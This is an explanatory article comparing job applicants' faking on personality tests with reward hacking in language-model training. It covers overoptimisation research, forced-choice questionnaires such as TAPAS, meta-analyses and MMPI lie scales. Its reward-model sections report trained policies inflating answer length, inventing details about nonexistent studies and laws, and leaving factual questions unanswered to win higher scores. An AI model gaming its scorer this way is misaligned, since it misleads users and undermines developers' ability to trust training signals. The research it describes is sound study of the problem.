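# Countermeasures against faking in psychological tests and against exploitation of reward models

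## Faking on tests and exploitation of reward models

Employers give personality questionnaires to job applicants, and AI developers use reward models to score the answers of language models during training. Both use a score to estimate something harder to observe, such as how dependable a person will be at work or how good an answer is, and the score can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. Psychologists call this faking when a person does it by answering untruthfully, and AI researchers call it reward hacking when it results from training a language model. Test designers have responded with forced-choice questionnaires, lie scales, warnings and response-time checks. Designers of reward models have tried adversarial training, consistency checks, combining several models and penalising uncertain scores.

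A job applicant has to rate the statement "I always finish what I start" from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). An honest rating would be 3, but the applicant wants the job, can guess what the employer hopes to see, and marks 5. Something similar can happen when a developer trains a language model to give better answers. A second model, the reward model, scores each answer from the model being trained, which researchers call the policy. Training then makes the policy more likely to give the kinds of answer that score high. If longer answers tend to score higher, the policy's answers get longer, whether or not the extra text helps anyone.

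The second case is common. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training of the open model Qwen3-8B doubled the average length of its answers on one chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments). A modified method that limited length reached comparable or better quality with an average of 1,178 tokens, so most of the added text was unnecessary.

An applicant who fakes a test knows what an honest answer would be and departs from it, but a policy can exploit a reward model without any such knowledge. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a procedure that keeps high-scoring outputs can concentrate on a scorer's mistakes even if nothing in the system represents them as mistakes.

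### How much applicants fake

A test's construct is the attribute its designers want to measure. The item "I always finish what I start", for example, is meant to measure conscientiousness, the tendency to be orderly, persistent and dependable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) defines construct validity as the accumulated evidence for reading a score as an indicator of a construct. Construct validity applies to an interpretation of scores, not to the questionnaire itself, so the same questionnaire may measure conscientiousness well among employees who fill it in for their own development and less well among people competing for a job. Criterion validity, which is narrower and more practical, is the correlation between the score and an outcome the test should predict, such as job performance.

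Faking means answering a test untruthfully to obtain a better result than honest answers would give. Researchers can rarely see it in a single person, because they do not know the honest answer. What they can measure is score inflation, the rise in average scores between a low-stakes setting and a high-stakes one, where the score decides something the test-taker wants. They usually express it in standard deviations:

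d = (mean score under high stakes − mean score under low stakes) / standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a five-point scale, d = 0.5 is a rise of 0.3 points.

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson et al., 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared applicants with non-applicants. Across all jobs, applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (d = 0.45) and emotional stability (d = 0.44), and only slightly higher on openness (d = 0.13) and extraversion (d = 0.11). If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.45 puts the average applicant above about 67% of non-applicants. For some jobs, including sales, the order of the traits by size of difference changed substantially, which suggests that applicants raise their scores on whichever traits they think the job calls for. The differences were smaller than in experiments where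 researchers told people to fake, so real applicants on average do not shift their scores as far as people can.

The weakness of this design is that applicants and non-applicants are different people. People applying for sales jobs may really be more or less outgoing than the comparison group. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, avoided this problem by pooling 20 studies in which the same people took a test twice, once as real applicants and once when little depended on it. Mean scores were moderately higher under high stakes, and scores varied slightly less. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* gives effect sizes from this meta-analysis of about d = 0.44 for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness. The conscientiousness figure is close to the older one, but the extraversion figure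 is four times as large. A difference between the groups in the older studies could have hidden some of the faking, though the two sets of studies may also have covered different jobs.

Hu and Connelly also found that scores were more inflated, and the two rankings of the same people agreed less, when the high-stakes test came first. The measured size of faking therefore depends partly on the order of the tests, possibly because people who have already answered honestly remember their answers and stay close to them.

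People also fake to different degrees, which an average doesn't show. *Testing personality in student selection*, a study of university applicants, again found faking, most of all on emotional stability, while conscientiousness appeared less prone to it (unlike in the pooled figures). Characteristics such as gender, intelligence and conscientiousness were poor predictors of who would fake. The harm comes from this unevenness. If everyone added the same half point, an employer hiring the top ten would still hire the same people, but when some add a full point and others nothing, the order changes and the scores can become less predictive. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, found consistently higher validity where the stakes were low.

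### How a policy trains against a reward model

A reward model starts from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, since picking is easier than giving an answer a mark out of ten. To turn picks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a judge prefers one to the other:

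P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero, and adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

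The formula assumes a good deal about human preferences. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as this kind of training is usually called, lists ways in which real preferences violate those assumptions. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and have several dimensions that a single number cannot represent separately.

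A reward model also learns incidental features that correlate with preferred answers. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the scores of a standard Bradley-Terry reward model correlated 0.53 with answer length, although the training data contained no explicit preference for length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) had already found, on three datasets, that RLHF relies to a surprising extent on making answers longer. Newer reward models that write out a verdict in words have the same problem. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that its reward model of this kind scored longer outputs higher regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and that testing for and correcting this bias before training often failed to keep it from returning during training.

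The policy then trains against the finished reward model. Developers seldom let it chase the score freely, because far from its starting point a policy may produce repeated text, switches of language or plain nonsense that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for drift, and the quantity that training raises becomes

reward − λ × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, which developers call the reference model. It is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the probability the policy gives an answer minus the logarithm of the probability the reference model gives it. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often writes answers the reference model would almost never write. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a penalty on KL divergence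 as the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026.

The best possible policy under this rule multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward / λ), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 7.4 when λ = 0.5, but only 1.6 when λ = 2. A smaller λ therefore makes training rely more on the reward model, including its errors.

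Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the language model against it. The language model writes n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This also moves the output away from the reference model, by a KL divergence of roughly log n − (n − 1)/n, and can select answers that the reward model overrates.

### Measuring overoptimisation

To detect when a rising reward stops meaning better answers, researchers need a second, more trusted score, but asking people at every stage of training would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller reward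 models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised policies against a proxy and measured the gold reward along the way.

Gold reward first rose and then fell, while proxy reward went on rising. That later stage is overoptimisation. Writing k for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that two short formulas fit the gold curve:

- best-of-n: gold reward = k(α − βk)
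- reinforcement learning: gold reward = k(α − β log k)

Here α describes how much the score improves in the first steps, and β how quickly that gain decays. For best-of-n, the improvement peaks at k = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance, whatever their size.

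Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the proxy keeps scoring longer answers higher even at lengths where they are no longer better. If the proxy instead differed from gold reward only by independent random noise, optimisation would partly select answers whose noise happened to be high, but under fairly mild assumptions gold reward would still rise with proxy reward, only more slowly.

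With or without a KL penalty, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. A larger caveat is that the gold model is itself a reward model, not a group of people. The study can therefore show a proxy diverging from its labels, but it cannot test whether those labels match what people want.

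The experiment used GPT-3 models and is now four years old, but its basic finding has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward comes from a checklist of criteria. In its medical test, gold reward peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while proxy reward climbed to 72%.

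Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this term by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a policy that moves further than its data can support risks overoptimisation.

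The fall in gold reward is not inevitable. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against reward models from both families, using two larger reward models as gold. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and in an exploratory run with a looser penalty, gold reward fell further from its peak. This is consistent with the early-stopping interpretation from 2022, since the penalty may only have kept the policies from reaching the region where gold reward drops.

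They also found that the form of the exploitation depended on the reward model. Neither reward model checked facts. One gave high scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in at least 97% of probes. The other gave high scores to answers that seemed diligent, and policies trained against it left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Similarly, applicants for sales jobs raise their scores on different traits than other applicants do.

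### Three questions for every countermeasure

A countermeasure can succeed in one way and fail in another, so it helps to put three separate questions to each.

1. Does it reduce inflation? For a test, this means a smaller d between low and high stakes. For a reward model, it means less proxy gain without gold gain.
2. Does it preserve the ranking? The people or answers that would come first on honest answers or gold reward should still come first.
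3. Does it preserve the link to the outcome that matters, whether that is performance in the job or the worth of the answer to the person who asked?

Reports of success often rest on the first question, which is the easiest to answer and the least informative. In Wahi's limiting case for reward models, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is inflated, but this does no harm because the answers are still ranked correctly. Conversely, a correction can remove the average inflation and leave the ranking wrong. Suppose four applicants take a test honestly and again when applying for a job. The employer learns that applicants score half a point too high on average and subtracts 0.5 from everyone, which leaves their order unchanged.

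| Applicant | Honest score | Score when applying | After subtracting 0.5 | Later job rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 80 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 70 |
| C | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 60 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 50 |
| Mean | 3.25 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 65 |
| Correlation with job rating | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | |

The correction removes all of the inflation, but Applicant C, who faked most, still ranks first and gets the job, and the correlation with later performance stays at 0.55. Subtracting a constant from a reward model's scores would have no effect either, because the constant cancels out of the formula for the best policy, so training would lead to the same policy.

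Experiments show that the second and third questions can also have different answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of AI judge for creative writing. At every size tested, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of story pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with judges that gave only a verdict produced policies that the gold model rated higher. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause, and the gold model agreed with only 79% of the readers' votes it was trained on. Still, ranking a fixed set of answers well did not guarantee a good result from training.

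*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) helps explain why two proxies with the same overall correlation with human ratings can bring different gains. It uses texts rated by several people in place of a gold model, and approximates the gain in human-rated quality under gentle optimisation as A√KL + B·KL. A reflects how well proxy and human ratings agree overall. B also depends on the quality of items whose proxy scores are far from average, and it matters more as selection concentrates on the top scorers. An employer who hires only the top few applicants has the same problem, because a test may rank them fairly well overall but poorly among the highest scorers, where the people who faked most are likely to be.

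## Forced-choice questionnaires: the US Army's experience and the meta-analyses

An applicant who rates statements one at a time can give a high rating to everything that sounds good. A forced-choice questionnaire prevents this by presenting two or more statements together, such as "I keep my papers in order" and "I make friends easily", and making the applicant pick the one that fits best. Both statements are flattering, so an applicant who takes credit for one gives up credit for the other. Psychologists first built such questionnaires in the 1940s. The US armed forces have worked on them since the 1990s because the military tests very large numbers of applicants who have good reason to fake.

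### Matching statements for desirability

The format only hinders faking if the statements in a pair are about equally attractive. Job applicants can easily tell that "I finish what I start" looks better than "I often lose my temper". Test designers therefore estimate how desirable each statement looks and pair statements with similar values. Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021), in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, used a computer program to do this. Each statement had a desirability value between 0 and 1, taken from a study where people were told to fake. Under the stricter of two rules, the program could pair statements only if their values were within 0.10 of each other.

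Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011) developed a model of how people answer such pairs, building on ideas that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in the 1920s. In this Thurstonian model, each statement has a felt utility, roughly how well it seems to fit at that moment, and the person picks the statement with the higher utility:

utility = μ + λ × trait level + ε

Here μ is the statement's general appeal, λ is how strongly its utility depends on the trait it measures, and ε is random variation from one moment to the next.

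Suppose an applicant's honest utilities are 0.2 for the statement about papers and 0.8 for the one about friends. The table shows what happens when the applicant fakes by adding some amount to each utility.

| | Papers in order | Friends easily | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2 | 0.8 | Friends |
| Adds 1.5 to both | 1.7 | 2.3 | Friends |
| Adds 1.5 to papers, 0.5 to friends | 1.7 | 1.3 | Papers |

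If applicants rated each statement separately, both kinds of faking would raise both ratings. When they choose between two statements, only the difference matters, as in the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models, so anything the applicant adds equally to both cancels out. The honest gap between the statements here is 0.6, so faking changes the choice only if it raises the lower statement by over 0.6 more than the higher one. An applicant for a bookkeeping job might well do this.

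In the same example, if 0.2 and 0.8 are average utilities and the difference between the two utilities varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 1, the honest applicant picks the statement about friends 73% of the time. Faking that adds the same amount to both utilities leaves this at 73%, while faking that adds more to the other statement lowers it to 34%. Matching the statements can make the two additions similar for people who just want to look good in general, but it can't make them equal for every job. It also offers little protection against someone who knows which traits the employer scores.

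### Scores that cannot compare people

The cancelling that blocks faking also removes information. A simple tally of choices shows which of a person's traits are strong relative to their other traits, but not how strong those traits are compared with other people's.

A questionnaire might have 20 blocks, each with one statement about conscientiousness, one about sociability and one about calmness. The test-taker ranks the three statements in each block, and the traits they describe get 2, 1 and 0 points in that order, so everyone's scores add up to 60. Suppose one applicant's true levels on the three traits are 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, and another's are 4, 3 and 2. Both tend to rank the statements in the same order, so both could score 35, 20 and 5. The employer would then see equal conscientiousness scores for two people whose true levels differ by five points.

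Psychologists call such scores ipsative. Because the total is fixed, a higher score on one trait means a lower score on at least one other. With k traits of equal variance, the correlations between the trait scores must average −1/(k − 1), or −0.25 for five traits, even if the traits are unrelated. The change in points between honest and faked answers, averaged over all traits, is always zero, however much people fake. An average near zero is therefore poor evidence that applicants failed to raise the one score an employer cares about.

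Normative scores allow comparisons between people. Designers can get them by pairing two statements about the same trait, though one statement will then usually look better than the other. Quasi-ipsative scores lie in between. Their total differs from person to person, and a gain on one trait need not mean a loss on another. This happens, for example, when some of the statements are not scored.

Thurstonian scoring, another way to compare people, estimates the trait levels that would best explain all of a person's choices, rather than tallying them. How well it works depends on how the statements are paired. A choice between two favourable statements mostly shows the difference between two traits. Someone who picks "I keep my papers in order" over "I get nervous easily" is probably orderly, calm or both, so this choice gives information about the overall level of the two traits. But this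 pair also has an obvious better answer. To get scores that compare people well, designers have to match some statements less closely on desirability.

### ABLE and AIM

The Army began with a questionnaire made up of single statements, the Assessment of Background and Life Experiences (ABLE). It measured six aspects of temperament and included a lie scale, a set of items meant to reveal faking. According to *Prediction of performance by non-cognitive traits* (Drasgow, 2020), a Defense Department advisory committee considered ABLE for testing people who wanted to enlist in the early 1990s. Results under research conditions were good, but the committee advised against using it because applicants could easily fake their answers to single statements. The Army never used ABLE for screening.

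Army researchers then developed AIM (Assessment of Individual Motivation), a forced-choice questionnaire for the same six traits. Each item has four statements, two fairly favourable and two fairly unfavourable, each about a different trait. The test-taker marks the statement most like them and the one least like them. In research, AIM resisted faking and predicted which soldiers would leave during their first term about as well as ABLE had.

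Research of this kind leaves out coaching, because people in a study normally see the items for the first time and have nobody to advise them. Drasgow points out that recruiters can coach real applicants, and that AIM had only one fixed form with fairly few items, so a good set of answers would have worked for everyone. In the utility model, a coached applicant knows which of two equally attractive statements earns the points and can add utility to that one alone, so matching the statements on attractiveness does not prevent this.

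### TAPAS and the Air Force studies

AIM's single form had taken painstaking work to build, and mass testing would have required many more forms. The Army therefore turned to TAPAS (Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System), in which a computer assembles pairs of statements during the test. The two statements in a pair usually concern different traits and are about equally desirable, and the applicant picks the one that is "more like me".

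Rose, Manley and Weissmuller (2013), in *Development of Two- and Three-Factor Classification Models for Air Force Battlefield Airmen*, explain that the computer updates its estimate of the person's traits after each answer and looks for a pair of statements that will be informative about them. It can also limit how often any statement appears. Since every applicant gets a different test, a recruiter cannot hand out an answer key, but could still give general advice, such as always picking the statement about hard work.

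Unlike ordinary rating scales, TAPAS is scored with an ideal-point model, which assumes that people agree most with statements close to their own level. A very tidy person may therefore reject "My room is about as tidy as most", just as a messy person does. The model lets designers use moderate statements, which ordinary methods of test construction often discard, so the computer has more statements from which to form matched pairs.

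The Army gave TAPAS to new soldiers in 2007 and 2008 and later moved it into applicant testing. Rose and colleagues list its flexibility and resistance to faking among the reasons for the move. AUSA's *Army Adds New Test for Incoming Soldiers* describes a three-year pilot in which thousands of recruits took the 120-question test alongside the usual aptitude tests.

Air Force researchers tested the resistance to faking directly by giving TAPAS again during basic training to recruits who had taken it as applicants. They told one group to answer honestly and another to fake good, meaning to make the best possible impression. According to Drasgow, who helped develop TAPAS, the two groups differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations on every trait. The faking group scored 1.86 standard deviations higher on a separate social desirability scale, which shows that the instructions had worked. Both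 groups' scores had changed in much the same way since they were applicants, with somewhat lower dominance and somewhat higher selflessness and respect for rules.

So these recruits could hardly raise their TAPAS scores, but they had no coach and no job at stake. It is more reassuring that the honest group's scores did not drop across the board on the retest, because they should have if the recruits had heavily inflated their scores when they applied. Basic training may itself have changed some of the answers, though, which weakens this comparison.

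TAPAS scores from real use predict some outcomes. Rose and colleagues cite follow-up data on four large Army occupations, in which attrition (early departure from the service) was about 300% higher among soldiers in the bottom fifth of TAPAS scores than among those in the top fifth. Nye, White and colleagues (2020) studied soldiers in five occupations at the end of training. According to Drasgow's summary, adding TAPAS to aptitude tests raised the multiple correlation with a measure of motivation and discipline by 0.19 to 0.28. The gain was 0.04 to 0.13 for attrition within twelve months and small for job knowledge.

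Such results show that the scores are useful, but not how much of their usefulness is due to forced choice. Measuring that requires the same people to answer similar content in several formats. Chernyshenko, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Development of Three Static Personality Research Forms and On-Line Scoring Tools*, did this with about 350 Air Force recruits. They built three fixed questionnaires for the same 15 traits, all from TAPAS statements. The first used single statements. The second paired statements about the same trait, one more extreme than the other. The third mostly paired similarly desirable statements about different traits. The recruits first answered honestly, then tried to convince the Air Force that they would make good airmen.

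| | Single statements | Same-trait pairs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise when faking (d) | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Average reliability, honest answers | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Variance in work outcomes explained, honest answers | 38% | 27% | 22% |
| Variance in work outcomes explained, faked answers | 11% | 3% | 6% |

(Reliability is the share of the differences in scores that does not come from random error. The last two rows average the adjusted figures for five outcomes, such as communication and leadership.)

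Same-trait pairs also force a choice, yet faking raised those scores almost as much as it raised single-statement scores, so the protection must come mainly from the matching. The protection also varied by trait. On matched pairs, faking did not raise physical conditioning scores at all, but it raised achievement scores by 0.62, slightly more than the 0.58 with single statements. Recruits apparently guessed that the Air Force wants hard workers and picked statements about hard work over others.

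The most damaging result, in the last row of the table, is that none of the formats predicted much once the recruits faked, and matched pairs predicted no better than single statements. The comparison somewhat favours single statements, because the recruits rated their own work outcomes on the same kind of agreement scale. Still, the matched pairs lost most of their predictive power while their average scores hardly changed, so a small d did not show that the scores still meant the same thing.

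### Why the meta-analyses disagree

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores under low and high stakes, including simulated high stakes. On average, scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher under high stakes. Questionnaires resisted faking better when their designers had balanced the statements in desirability and used normative scoring. Scores rose more on traits highly relevant to the job, as the utility model predicts.

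The figure of 0.06 is probably too low. A 2021 meta-analysis of 82 samples with 106,266 people raised several objections to the 2019 analysis. The most serious concerns a single TAPAS study that supplied more than 120,000 of the 2019 analysis's participants. The group counted as honest in that study had taken TAPAS alongside real selection tests, and nobody had told them that their TAPAS answers were for research only. If both groups were trying to look good, the difference between them would be small in any format. The 2021 meta-analysis also found that the earlier one had counted some participants twice and put some questionnaires in the wrong scoring category.

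They report their own results separately by trait, scoring type and setting. The table gives their figures for applicants compared with non-applicants, next to the average of two older meta-analyses (one by Birkeland and colleagues) of mostly single-statement questionnaires. A negative number means applicants scored lower.

| Trait | Single statements | Ipsative | Quasi-ipsative |
|---|---|---|---|
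| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Openness | 0.31 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.05 |

In the quasi-ipsative format, inflation averages close to zero across the five traits. But conscientiousness, the trait with the broadest record of predicting job performance, is inflated almost exactly as much as with single statements. When applicants have to choose, they seem to choose conscientiousness, so their other scores stay flat or fall. An employer who selects mainly on conscientiousness would gain little from this format.

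The 2021 meta-analysis recommends quasi-ipsative questionnaires as the most resistant type. Its main evidence comes from experiments in which the same people answered honestly and then faked. After correction for measurement error, their conscientiousness scores rose by 0.49 on quasi-ipsative questionnaires and by 1.27 on ipsative ones. The recommendation is less secure than it sounds, because the ipsative figure comes from six samples with 366 people, the order was reversed among real applicants, and a few very large samples dominate the quasi-ipsative figures for applicants.

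All of these comparisons are between forced-choice and single-statement studies of different people, who applied for different jobs under different conditions. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by including only studies with matched questionnaires in both formats. On average, faking raised scores by 0.75 standard deviations with single statements and 0.41 with forced choice, a 45% reduction. On traits that were desirable in the particular context, which people had most reason to fake, the increases were 0.99 and 0.61, a 38% reduction.

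This is the best available estimate of the effect of the format itself. It is compatible with the lower averages elsewhere because an average over all traits includes many that nobody bothers to fake and some whose scores fall as people raise others. How much score inflation an employer will see depends on the job and possibly on whether applicants have been coached.

### Less inflation without better prediction

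If faking distorts the ranking of applicants, reducing it should improve prediction. Huber and colleagues tested this with 652 adults recruited online, almost all of them employed. Each person completed either a single-statement questionnaire or one of two forced-choice versions, all covering the same 15 traits. Statements in a pair could differ in desirability by up to 0.10 in the strict version and up to 0.20 in the relaxed version. Some participants answered once honestly and once as the ideal job candidate. Others answered once, with a chance of a $10 bonus if their personality was one that employers want.

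Instructed faking raised single-statement scores by an average of 0.81 standard deviations. It raised forced-choice scores by 0.28 in the relaxed version and 0.27 in the strict one, so closer matching made almost no difference to the average. In the forced-choice formats, drive, ambition and cooperativeness rose by about 0.6 to 0.8, assertiveness did not change, and sensitivity fell by about 0.2. The bonus was a weak incentive, raising average scores by 0.13 or less in every format, so the study provides little evidence about faking of realistic strength.

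To test how well the personality scores predicted outcomes, the researchers correlated them with education and grades, self-reported behaviour at work, and a test of emotional judgement. They kept the 23 combinations of trait and outcome that showed a clear relationship across all conditions. With honest answers, the average correlation was 0.15 in every format. With faked answers, it was still 0.15 for single statements, but 0.09 for relaxed forced choice and 0.14 for strict. These differences were not statistically significant. Forced choice had reduced score inflation by about two thirds but had not improved criterion validity.

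The 0.15 for faked single-statement answers is surprising. People's faked scores correlated only 0.32 with their honest scores on the same scales, so the questionnaire was no longer measuring the same traits well, yet it predicted as well as it did when they answered honestly. Huber and colleagues propose that it had begun to measure something else. Someone who poses as an ideal employee needs an idea of what a good employee is like, and people with a better idea may also do better at work.

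Their further analysis supports this. When people fake on single statements, they tend to raise all their ratings together, so a single general factor accounts for much of the variation in scores. Its share was 36% with honest answers and 61% with faked ones, but never more than 22% in the forced-choice versions. After the researchers removed the general factor statistically, the average correlation for faked single-statement scores fell from 0.15 to 0.01. The test of emotional judgement, which has right answers that nobody can fake, also supports this. Faked single-statement scores correlated 0.27 with it, compared with 0.16 for honest ones, although only two of the 23 combinations involved this test.

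If the explanation is right, faking on single statements damages construct validity while criterion validity still appears sound. Forced choice suppresses the general factor, which removes a source of prediction that has little to do with the traits the test is meant to measure. Whether this is a loss depends on the employer. An employer who only wants to predict performance may not care where the prediction comes from, but one who needs a calm person for an emergency control room does.

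The researchers had not designed the experiment to test this explanation, and instructed faking is more extreme than most applicants' behaviour. The experiment's main result also conflicts with the matched comparisons of Speer and colleagues, in which the two formats had similar criterion validity overall but forced choice predicted better when people faked. A meta-analysis normally deserves more weight than one experiment, but the Air Force recruits showed no such advantage either, so the advantage may depend on the outcome measures or on how hard people fake.

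Preventing faking can raise validity only by as much as faking lowers it. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples and found that the average difference in validity was 0.05 for the least affected of the five broad traits. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, likewise conclude that faking lowers validity but leaves meaningful predictive value.

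Forced choice is easier to justify when an employer uses a fixed pass mark, because lower score inflation means fewer people pass by faking. An employer who hires the highest scorers needs a better ranking, and the evidence that forced choice provides one is mixed. Huber and colleagues suggest selecting on traits that predict performance but don't attract fakers, and adding unscored statements about attractive traits such as ambition. Some of the applicants' faking would then have no effect on their scores, at least until a coach finds out which statements are scored.

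## Lie scales and score corrections

A lie scale uses a separate set of items in a questionnaire to estimate how much applicants faked, but it doesn't make faking harder, as forced choice does. The employer can then take points off applicants who seem to have exaggerated, or disregard their results. Either step makes sense only if high lie-scale scores come from faking, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether they do.

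### What the scales contain

Most lie-scale items describe unlikely virtues, good habits that hardly anyone always keeps. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, give the examples "I don't gossip about other people's business" and "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught". A person may truthfully claim one or two of these virtues, but on the usual interpretation, someone who claims nearly all of them is exaggerating and has probably exaggerated elsewhere in the questionnaire.

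The best-known lie scales belong to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists use to assess mental disorders and sometimes to screen people for jobs. Its second edition, the MMPI-2, has 567 true-or-false statements. *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires* describes three of its scales for detecting underreporting, which means hiding problems or claiming unusual strengths.

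| Scale | Items | Answers that raise the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (Lie) | 15 | Denying common faults | "False" to "I do not always tell the truth" |
| K (Correction) | 30 | Denying emotional difficulties | "False" to "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" |
| S (Superlative Self-Presentation) | 50 | Claiming great virtue and excellent adjustment | "True" to "I have never felt better in my life than I do now" |

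The K scale came with a formula for correcting other scores. According to Butcher (2018), in *25 Historical Highlights in Assessing Closed-Mindedness, Defensiveness and Dogmatism*, Paul Meehl and Starke Hathaway developed the scale in 1946 as a suppressor variable, which may predict little by itself but improves another score's predictions by removing unwanted variation from it. Some patients with serious disorders had normal-looking results because they held back, so the formula adds the full K score to two of the clinical scales and part of it to three others. The scale of bodily complaints receives half, so two patients who both score 8 on it, with K scores of 10 and 20, end up with 13 and 18. The correction adds points because the clinical scales count problems, which defensive people underreport. The same reasoning calls for subtracting points on a test of attractive traits, since fakers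 exaggerate those.

Outside clinical work, researchers and employers more often use the Marlowe-Crowne scale, with 33 true-or-false items, or the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR), with 40 rated items. One BIDR score measures impression management, a deliberate attempt to look good to others, which fits the definition of faking. The other measures self-deceptive enhancement, which does not fit because the person sincerely holds the flattering view of themselves.

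The MMPI-2 also has two scales for people who answer without paying attention to the content. VRIN (Variable Response Inconsistency) uses pairs of statements with similar or opposite meanings and counts contradictory answers, which are common when someone answers at random. TRIN (True Response Inconsistency) uses pairs with opposite meanings to find people who answer nearly everything "true" or nearly everything "false". Neither detects faking, because a faker reads the statements carefully and can answer them consistently. Gonzalez, Novo and Farrajota (2022), in *Detecting underreport in real-world assessment contexts*, therefore used VRIN and TRIN as a first filter, dropping 60 of 1,438 participants for careless or mechanical answers before looking for underreporting among the rest.

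### How many fakers a scale catches

Baer and Miller (2002) pooled experiments that compared people who took the MMPI-2 under standard instructions with people told to underreport. The two groups differed by an average of 1.25 standard deviations on the underreporting scales, according to Gonzalez and colleagues. In *Identifying positive impression management using the MMPI-2 and the MMPI-2-RF*, Picard, Aparcero and colleagues (2023) updated the analysis with 27 studies and found similar differences of 1.30 for L, 1.23 for S and 1.01 for K. In the MMPI-2-RF, a shorter revision of the test, the differences were 1.16 for L and 1.21 for K.

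These differences are large, but the two groups' scores still overlap a good deal. Baer and Miller also estimated that about 30% of people underreport in settings such as hiring and child custody disputes. The table applies both of their figures to 1,000 applicants, assuming that the scores of fakers and honest people follow bell curves of equal width.

| Cut-off (standard deviations above the honest average) | Fakers flagged, of 300 | Honest applicants flagged, of 700 |
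|---|---|---|
| 0.625 (halfway between the groups) | 220 | 186 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 47 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 |

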